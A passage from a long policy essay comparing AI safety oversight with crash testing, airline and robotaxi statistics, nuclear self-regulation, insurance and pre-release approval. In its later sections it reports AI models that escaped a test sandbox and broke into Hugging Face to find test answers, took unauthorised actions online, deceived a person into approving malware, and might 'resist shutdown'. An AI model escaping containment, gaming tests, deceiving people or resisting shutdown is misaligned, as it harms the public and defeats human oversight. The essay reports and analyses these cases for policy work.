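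METR has shown that a tester can publish findings that the company under review might not welcome. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down, and the company was about to go public. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

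However, readers could not see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would have shown other companies how to go faster and so increased the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable defence, and it applies to much of the evidence an outsider would want. Redactions aren't always so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Anyone can watch the film of a crash test, but when an AI assessment is heavily redacted, readers have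 to trust METR's judgement.

### Who pays the testers, and what they test

METR is funded by donations and doesn't take money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates. AVERI, which audits AI companies, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind.

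By contrast, Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one contract, but it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has little to gain from alarming them. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that pooled or government funding would be better, though neither exists yet.

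IIHS has an advantage over all of these testers because the insurers who fund it save money when fewer people get hurt. METR's donors may care just as much about safety, but its funding depends on their continued goodwill. No industry with a direct financial stake in preventing AI failures pays for AI testing on a comparable scale.

The companies also decide which testers to let in, and there is less agreement about what to measure than there is in car testing. A carmaker knows how fast its car will hit the IIHS barrier and which forces on the dummy will lower its grade. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model. She says that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that when a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell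 whether training just taught it to pass. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, and her criticism applies equally to METR's work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Whether good companies will expose the bad ones

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that buyers can learn the truth even if nobody forces companies to disclose anything. Suppose four AI companies know that an honest audit would give their models safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume that each model has the average score, 60. The company with 90 therefore gains by publishing. Buyers now know that the other three average 50, so the company with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of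 40, so the company with 50 also publishes. The last company can stay silent, but buyers can work out that its score is 30.

Kierans and colleagues give careful companies another reason to be open. They argue that good safety records reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, because American courts judge negligence by whether the company acted reasonably. They also cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented safety management could lower liability and make insurance easier to get.

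The argument can fail if disclosure does a company too much harm. Suppose publishing hurts each company as much as losing 15 points would, because it helps rivals or people who want to sue. The companies with 90 and 70 still publish, since they gain 30 and 20 points. The company with 50 would gain only 10, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the worst one. McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that this harm can be large for frontier AI companies.

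Buyers also have to treat a seller's silence as bad news. Car buyers hardly reacted to the Jeep Patriot's poor crash grade, even though it was public. Large companies buying AI should do better, because they employ people who can read a system card and ask a supplier why something is missing, but individuals choosing a chatbot probably won't.

A third difficulty is that AI companies, unlike the companies in the example, may not know their own scores, because they find many of their failures only by looking for them. If one company monitors its agents closely and publishes 19 incidents, while a rival barely monitors its own and publishes two, the careful company looks worse. The rival isn't hiding anything, because it doesn't know what it missed. A company that competes on its reputation for safety could therefore lose sales by improving its monitoring, at least until buyers learn to ask how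 hard each company looked. A legal duty to monitor to a common standard would reduce this disadvantage, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets such a standard.

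## Whether failures can be counted and compared

Even if OpenAI's list of 19 incidents were complete, a customer couldn't use it to compare OpenAI with a rival without knowing how many tasks it covered, since 19 incidents in 1,000 tasks would be alarming but 19 in a billion might be an excellent record. The rival may also define incidents differently.

To compare failures fairly, people have to agree on what counts as a failure, record every case, and measure exposure (the amount of use). Dividing failures by exposure gives a rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles.

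Road deaths in the United States meet all three requirements. NHTSA's national database of fatal crashes covers every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Very few go unrecorded, because police investigate fatal crashes and every death needs a certificate. The Federal Highway Administration estimates that people drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 36,640 deaths in 2025 come to a little over one per 100 million miles. Less serious crashes are much harder to count. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

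### When failures are too rare to compare

Airline accidents also meet the three requirements, but they are so rare that even a perfect count may not show which airline is safer. Suppose one airline has a fatal accident every 14 million flights on average, and another has twice that risk. Each flies a million flights a year. After 14 years the safer airline should have had one fatal accident and the riskier one two, but the actual numbers depend on luck. If accidents happen independently, the chance of exactly k accidents when the average is m is:

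e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

This formula, the Poisson distribution, gives the following chances.

| Fatal accidents in 14 years | Safer airline | Riskier airline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% |

There is a 39% chance that the safer airline has had at least as many accidents as the riskier one. In about half of those cases the two are tied, and in the rest the safer airline looks worse. To get the 39%, we multiply the chance of each possible number of accidents at the riskier airline by the chance that the safer airline has at least that many, then add the results. The sum begins 0.135 × 1 + 0.271 × 0.632 + 0.271 × 0.264.

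More data would help, but it would take 140 years to bring the 39% down to about 4%, and by then neither airline would have the same aircraft, pilots or managers. Passengers could look at smaller failures instead, such as engines that shut down in flight, but Savage notes that such data can be hard to get and interpret.

An airline with no accidents is hard to judge for the same reason. If the risk of an accident per flight is p, the chance of n flights without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three", in which n trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3/n. An airline that has flown 14 million flights without a fatal accident could still have a risk of 1 in 4.7 million, which is worse than that of the riskier airline in the example.

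### How crash tests got around the problem

Deaths in any one car model are also few. Suppose 40 drivers a year die per million cars of one model and 20 per million of another, and 100,000 of each are on the road. After five years, about 20 drivers should have died in the first model and 10 in the second. That is enough to tell the models apart with the same confidence as after 140 years of flying. But carmakers redesign a model roughly every five years, so by the time buyers had the answer, they could no longer buy either car new.

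Crash tests are repeatable, so engineers can use them instead of accidents to compare two cars before many people have bought either. The grades from these tests are useful only if cars with better grades have fewer deaths. Researchers could confirm this because thousands of people die every year in cars whose grades are known.

### Counting wrong answers

Some AI failures are easy to count. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions with known answers and measures how often each model guesses on those it can't answer correctly. The firm decides what counts as a failure, sees every answer and knows how many questions it asked. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4%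 for Gemini 4 Argon.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 unanswered questions per model, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. A customer who worries about invented facts can therefore compare models on this measure more reliably than a passenger can compare airlines.

The rates are still easy to misread, because the exposure is only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 10, giving six wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 60, also giving six wrong answers. The first model's guessing rate is six times higher, but a user who asked both models those 100 questions would get the same number of false statements from each. Customers' questions also differ from the test's, so a law firm would do better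 to try the models on its own work.

### The safety record of robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, offers the best example of counting physical harm from an AI product. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo also voluntarily publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

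| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for those that drivers don't report. It includes every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

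An independent IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the general result. The researchers started with 1,692 crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Removing the many duplicates, and events such as a parking gate arm hitting a car, left 736 crashes. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They thought so for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

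Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have no fatal crash about a third of the time, so Waymo's clean record in those years proved little. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* reports that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 220 million miles, and that Waymo was not blamed for either. At the human rate, we would expect about five, but there would still be two or fewer about one time in seven by chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test the difference.

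A dispute in New York shows how easily such small numbers can mislead. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, by researchers from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo's rate was based on three crashes in 220 million miles, and the city's on 16 in 1.75 billion. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have equalled the city's. The newsletter Changing Lanes likewise noted that a single incident accounted for a third of the case against Waymo. The paper's own confidence intervals overlapped.

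The two rates also seem to use different definitions. City Journal, which favours robotaxis, points out that the city's taxi regulator counts only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability, while the figure for all New York vehicles includes fractures and concussions. All vehicles had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, but taxis and ride-hail cars had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones. If taxis had the same ratio as other vehicles, their rate would be about eight times Waymo's, though that adjustment is a guess. In Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, a co-author of the report says Waymo's cars "just haven't driven enough" to support the company's claims. This is a fair objection to comparing Waymo's deaths and serious injuries with those of professional drivers, but Waymo has had enough ordinary injury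 crashes for a firm comparison with drivers in general.

Other critics object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars, so a robotaxi can beat it without driving as well as a careful person in a new car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. In response, Waymo points to a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than recent models driven by people. Empty robotaxis also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody inside. But Waymo's advantage is just as large for airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether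 anyone is in the car.

A crash rate also leaves out every failure that doesn't end in a crash. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, no crash database would include the death. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) covered the good results, but the same outlet has criticised crash statistics for missing robotaxis that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Its *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) recounts that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

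Even for robotaxis, passengers can compare Waymo with human drivers but not with its competitors. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 for Zoox. It could not calculate a rate for either because no law makes companies disclose their mileage. A federal order requires companies to report crashes, but Waymo published its mileage voluntarily.

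### Failures without a usable record

Some harms fall between a robotaxi crash and a catastrophe. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed a relative's thoughts of self-harm before that person's suicide. A death is easy to define, but it is hard to establish whether the chatbot contributed to it. Some users would have died by suicide anyway, so a fair count would need a comparison with similar people who didn't use the product. The number of lawsuits also depends on how many families learn about the conversations and decide to sue.

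Catastrophic misuse and loss of control meet none of the three requirements. Neither has an agreed definition, and California and OpenAI give very different counts of OpenAI's incidents. No one has a complete record, and companies don't routinely publish how many tasks their agents perform.

The main problem, which better records would not solve, is that nobody can learn the rate of an event that hasn't happened. Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three in four years, or one every 16 months. Counting conversations instead of years makes the risk look tiny but doesn't change the answer. After a trillion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit is three per trillion, so another trillion could bring three catastrophes.

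The risk may be much lower than that, but a clean record is weak evidence either way. The rule also assumes that future trials resemble past ones, whereas AI companies keep releasing more capable models and giving them more to do.

### What people measure instead

Capability tests come closest to crash tests, because testers can repeat them before a model goes on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, for as little as $50 per run. Such a result shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how often harm would follow, which also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly others fix the flaws.

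A low score is harder to interpret, because testers may have missed abilities that better prompts or software tools would have revealed. A car's crash protection doesn't depend on the tester's skill in this way. Some companies also run uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. These trials measure the danger more directly, but researchers can't ethically let participants carry out an attack, so they still have to estimate how success in the trial relates to real harm.

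Incident databases record actual harm, but they are generally incomplete and don't measure how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on news reports that members of the public submit, so it is more likely to include incidents at well-known companies, which attract more reporters. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third, but a count without usage data shows only the doubling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the means of making AI responsible, including safety benchmarks, are not keeping up with the pace of deployment.

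Company scorecards are the simplest way for buyers to compare AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine of them in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded the companies in the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. Each company's overall grade is its average across the areas.

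Few of the indicators measure harm. Some cover how a company tests its models or protects whistleblowers. Others record whether it answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The averaging also gives information sharing as much weight as plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing therefore helps make up for its D+ for those plans, which was the highest grade any company received for them.

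The institute acknowledges many of these limits. It relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies report, and often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It says its assessment of current harms probably understates them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

The institute's method includes no check on whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm. Simply comparing grades with incident counts could make better grades appear to cause more incidents, because the counts also depend on how much people use each company's models and how hard each company looks for failures. OpenAI, which came second, has published 19 incidents, while Mistral, which came last, is a much smaller company. With only nine companies, even a link between grades and accurate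 incident rates could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can't check scores for catastrophic risk the way IIHS checked its crash-test scores, because they have no deaths to compare them with. They can make this kind of check for more common failures. Waymo tests a new version of its software in simulation and by other methods before putting it on the road, then uses crash rates to see whether those tests predicted its safety. Companies that sell AI agents could do something similar by agreeing on a definition of, say, an attempt to get around a security control, and publishing the number of attempts per million tasks. Customers could compare those rates if the companies monitored their agents equally well. But a low rate of small violations would suggest a low risk of catastrophe only if the two had similar causes, which is much less certain for AI than the link between damage to a crash-test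 dummy and a driver's death.

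## Whether firms and society survive the failures they learn from

Savage remarks that a passenger who learns that an airline is careless may die on that same trip. The airline can still lose customers, because millions of other people hear about the crash and can fly with someone else. A failure can therefore discipline a company only if enough buyers remain to choose differently. The company also has to survive long enough to suffer from its failure, since a bankrupt firm has no future sales to protect. And society has to be able to change the product, the rules or the people in charge afterwards.

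Even the worst car defects and plane crashes left nearly all buyers alive, and governments could still order a recall or ground a fleet. Companies have been less secure. ValuJet, for example, merged and changed its name after its 1996 crash.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $200 million a year. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, so for society the safeguard is well worth its cost. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Their expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, which is half the cost of the safeguard, so they won't buy it if they care only about money.

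Tougher courts wouldn't change this, because a $10 billion company would lose the same amount whether the judgment was $100 billion or $1 trillion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, concludes that judgments above a company's value deter nothing. The leading AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. But COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a company's value would fall if it caused a disaster on that scale.

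Companies in financial trouble have even less to lose, which is one reason airlines near bankruptcy are tempted to skimp on safety. Another reason, according to Savage, is that managers hope the savings will keep the airline operating until business improves. Financially healthy airlines can also be tempted if they want to raise their share price or attract a buyer.

Debt alone doesn't seem to make airlines careless. Savage reports that among smaller Canadian airlines with some equity, those with more debt were safer. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe, as their owners had no equity left to lose.

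Frontier AI companies also have large fixed costs. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic had reportedly committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing before its share sale, and could not cancel about 80% of that spending. A company with commitments this large needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long pause for safety could threaten its survival.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if its cars had waited for a remote worker's confirmation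 before moving again, or had carried safety drivers.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the dragging from being shown. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left it out. The company gave NHTSA the video the same day but did not correct the report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early on the morning after the crash.

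California suspended Cruise's permits (KQED, *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*). Cruise grounded its fleet, parted with almost all its executives and cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service.

In 2024, GM decided to stop funding Cruise, its self-driving taxi business. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, attributed the decision to the time and expense of expanding and to growing competition. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which cost it another $1.3 billion that year and earned little. A crash had made both expansion and competition harder, because Cruise's ride service had been suspended for over a year while its main rival, Waymo, prepared to enter more cities. A profitable company might have survived the same crash. In 2018,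 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later.

Cruise's service stopped before passengers could show whether they would stay away, so they had little to do with the company's end. Everyone except the company could survive the failure, and other robotaxi firms could learn from it. A company that can lose a $10 billion investment after one injury has a strong reason to prevent injuries, but also to hide them, which makes it harder for anyone else to learn.

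### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

One company's failure can threaten all its competitors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the owner never restarted it, and the undamaged reactor next to it stayed shut until 1985. Other utilities realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

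After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. It inspects every American nuclear plant and grades how well its owner runs it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them within the industry, so executives with poor grades face pressure from their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident and could close a plant whose owner ignored its peers.

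The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law first passed in 1957, strengthens the common interest because the owners of every licensed reactor can owe money after an accident at any one of them. Weil suggests similar shared liability for frontier AI developers. If five companies worth $10 billion each were liable for one another's disasters, $50 billion would be available to pay a judgment instead of $10 billion. Each company would also have a reason to care what the other four were doing.

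The nuclear example would be hard for AI companies to copy. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's failure may help them, as Cruise's probably helped Waymo. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also points out that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and one defect could cause losses in thousands of places at once.

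### When nobody is left to respond

An AI failure that killed everyone would leave no customers to switch suppliers and no rivals to learn from it. Common Dreams argues that only regulation beforehand can work against an existential risk, because liability insurance, compensation funds and capital requirements all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards.

Fear of extinction doesn't fix the incentive either. The owners of the $10 billion company lose the same amount of money whether it goes bankrupt or humanity ends. They would also lose their lives in the second case, which is a good reason to be careful but doesn't come from the market. But each owner would bear only a tiny share of the total harm, and one who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

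The argument also applies to disasters that people survive but can't reverse. Common Dreams cites a Reuters account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company told investors that its models could "resist shutdown". If a powerful system succeeded in doing so, customers might all want to leave and be unable to. People who think there is almost no chance of this can accept the argument and still believe the market is good enough. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

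### Smaller failures as warnings

One reply is that smaller but still serious AI failures will come before any that causes extinction, and will scare companies, customers and governments into acting.

AI models caused several incidents in the summer of 2026, none of which did substantial harm. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of OpenAI models' hacking ability, with their safety restrictions switched off. CSIS recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Meta disclosed a similar escape in early August. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update containing hidden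 malware.

The warnings had some effect. OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks on requiring developers to show that they take reasonable precautions. But President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, and by mid-October Congress had still not passed a federal AI law. The near miss at Dulles in 1974 was also a warning, but TWA's pilots were never told about it.

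The worst failures may also come without warning. Agents that break rules a little more often each year give people time to react. A model that suddenly made it much easier to build a biological weapon might not, and Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. A run of harmless incidents could even reassure people. Weil is more hopeful because the Hugging Face attack involved weakened safeguards and broken containment, which he expects to play a part in the gravest scenarios too.

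He would make companies pay for such warnings through punitive damages. If one near miss in 20 would have become a $100 billion catastrophe with slightly worse luck, a court could charge $5 billion for each near miss, which the $10 billion company could pay. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 20 or one in 20,000. Large penalties would also discourage companies from reporting near misses, whereas aviation's system works by protecting the people who report them.

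### Whether insurers and investors can price the risk

The other reply is that a market can respond before a disaster. If the law required the company in the example to carry $50 billion of liability insurance, an insurer would have to charge at least 1% of that, or $500 million a year. If the insurer could confirm that the $200 million safeguard worked, it would drop most of the charge, and the company would buy the safeguard to save money.

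Weil observes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. He thinks that to cover a new risk, they need only a price at which they are willing to insure it. They could charge more for AI models that are hard to evaluate, which would reward companies for being open.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that this would make AI much safer, because insurance did little to improve cybersecurity. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged customers by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers that improved their security often paid no less. Insurers that wanted to inspect customers more closely risked losing business to less demanding competitors. A surge in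 ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks like robotaxi crashes, which are visible and common enough to model. Even Weil agrees that premiums won't help with the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe can ignore any loss beyond its own capital, so its incentive is as weak as the AI company's.

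Investors don't seem to be pricing in a catastrophe either. When AI shares fell worldwide on a Monday in September 2026, Reuters linked the fall to industry leaders' calls to slow down, which threatened profits. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available, even though the company had warned them about its models' behaviour. They may have believed the warnings and ordered shares anyway, because shareholders can't lose more than they invest and nobody could collect on a correct bet that the world would end.

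### AI insurance in 2026

Most existing business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under this "silent" cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Insurers are now preparing to remove this cover.

Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while the other two remove parts of that cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to CSIS, it applies to "any actual or alleged use"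 of AI, so a claimant's allegation could be enough to trigger it.

CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law. Insurers have used few of these exclusions so far, and AIG says it has no current plans to use any. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to avoid any insurer that imposed them.

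A few specialists do sell AI cover, but in small amounts. The figures below come from CSIS, Hindustan Times and Weil.

| Cover or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that Armilla, a specialist, will cover per customer | $25 million |
| Most that Munich Re will cover for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, October 2025 | $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, paid from its own funds | $1.5 billion |
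| Estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States | $16 trillion |

In the earlier example, $300 million of cover would increase the company's incentive to buy a $200 million safeguard by only about $3 million a year. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the billions of dollars of cover the largest companies want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident.

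Insurers can pay for house fires because most houses don't burn in the same year. But thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI, and they can't test the most capable models when developers restrict access.

Weil wants the government to require frontier developers to carry as much insurance as private insurers could pay out, and to supervise the remaining risk itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, like that required of nuclear plants. CSIS proposes preparing a federal backstop for losses too large for insurers, starting with a national database of AI incidents. A backstop would make insurance easier to get, but it could weaken the incentive to be careful, since taxpayers would pay for the largest losses.

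Some proposals would instead reduce developers' liability. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit lawsuits over disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have less reason to buy insurance against harm that nobody could sue them for.

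### Approval before release

If neither buyers nor insurers can deal with a catastrophe, the remaining option is to stop dangerous models before they are sold. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 Amodei similarly argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if companies design them badly. American cars are an odd fit for this argument, since their makers certify them without prior approval. Amodei would limit the government's power to block releases or reverse them to the four risks he named, and would add protections against political favouritism.

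Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Strict tests do cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Anthropic's framework would partly avoid this problem by covering only companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

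The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to members of Congress is much weaker than aircraft certification, which makes the manufacturer show that its aircraft is safe. Under the bill, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

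Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the threshold and objects that AI companies could pay their own evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the payment could not depend on the result. But Weil compares such arrangements to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to be lenient because the companies they rated could take their business elsewhere. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in the House.

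Other objections apply to any approval system. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Anthropic found with its own voluntary policies that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to devote nearly all its compliance work to things that hardly matter. The agency also needs enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a framework that would require a federal test but let developers release a model if the testers missed a deadline. Under that framework, an understaffed agency would stop very little.

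Political abuse is also a realistic worry. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Since the government can evidently stop a model already, a law that defined the grounds for doing so and involved a judge might restrain officials as well as companies.

Approval before release would also come too late for some failures. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, the kind of test a regulator would require before approving them.

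## Harm to people who did not buy the product

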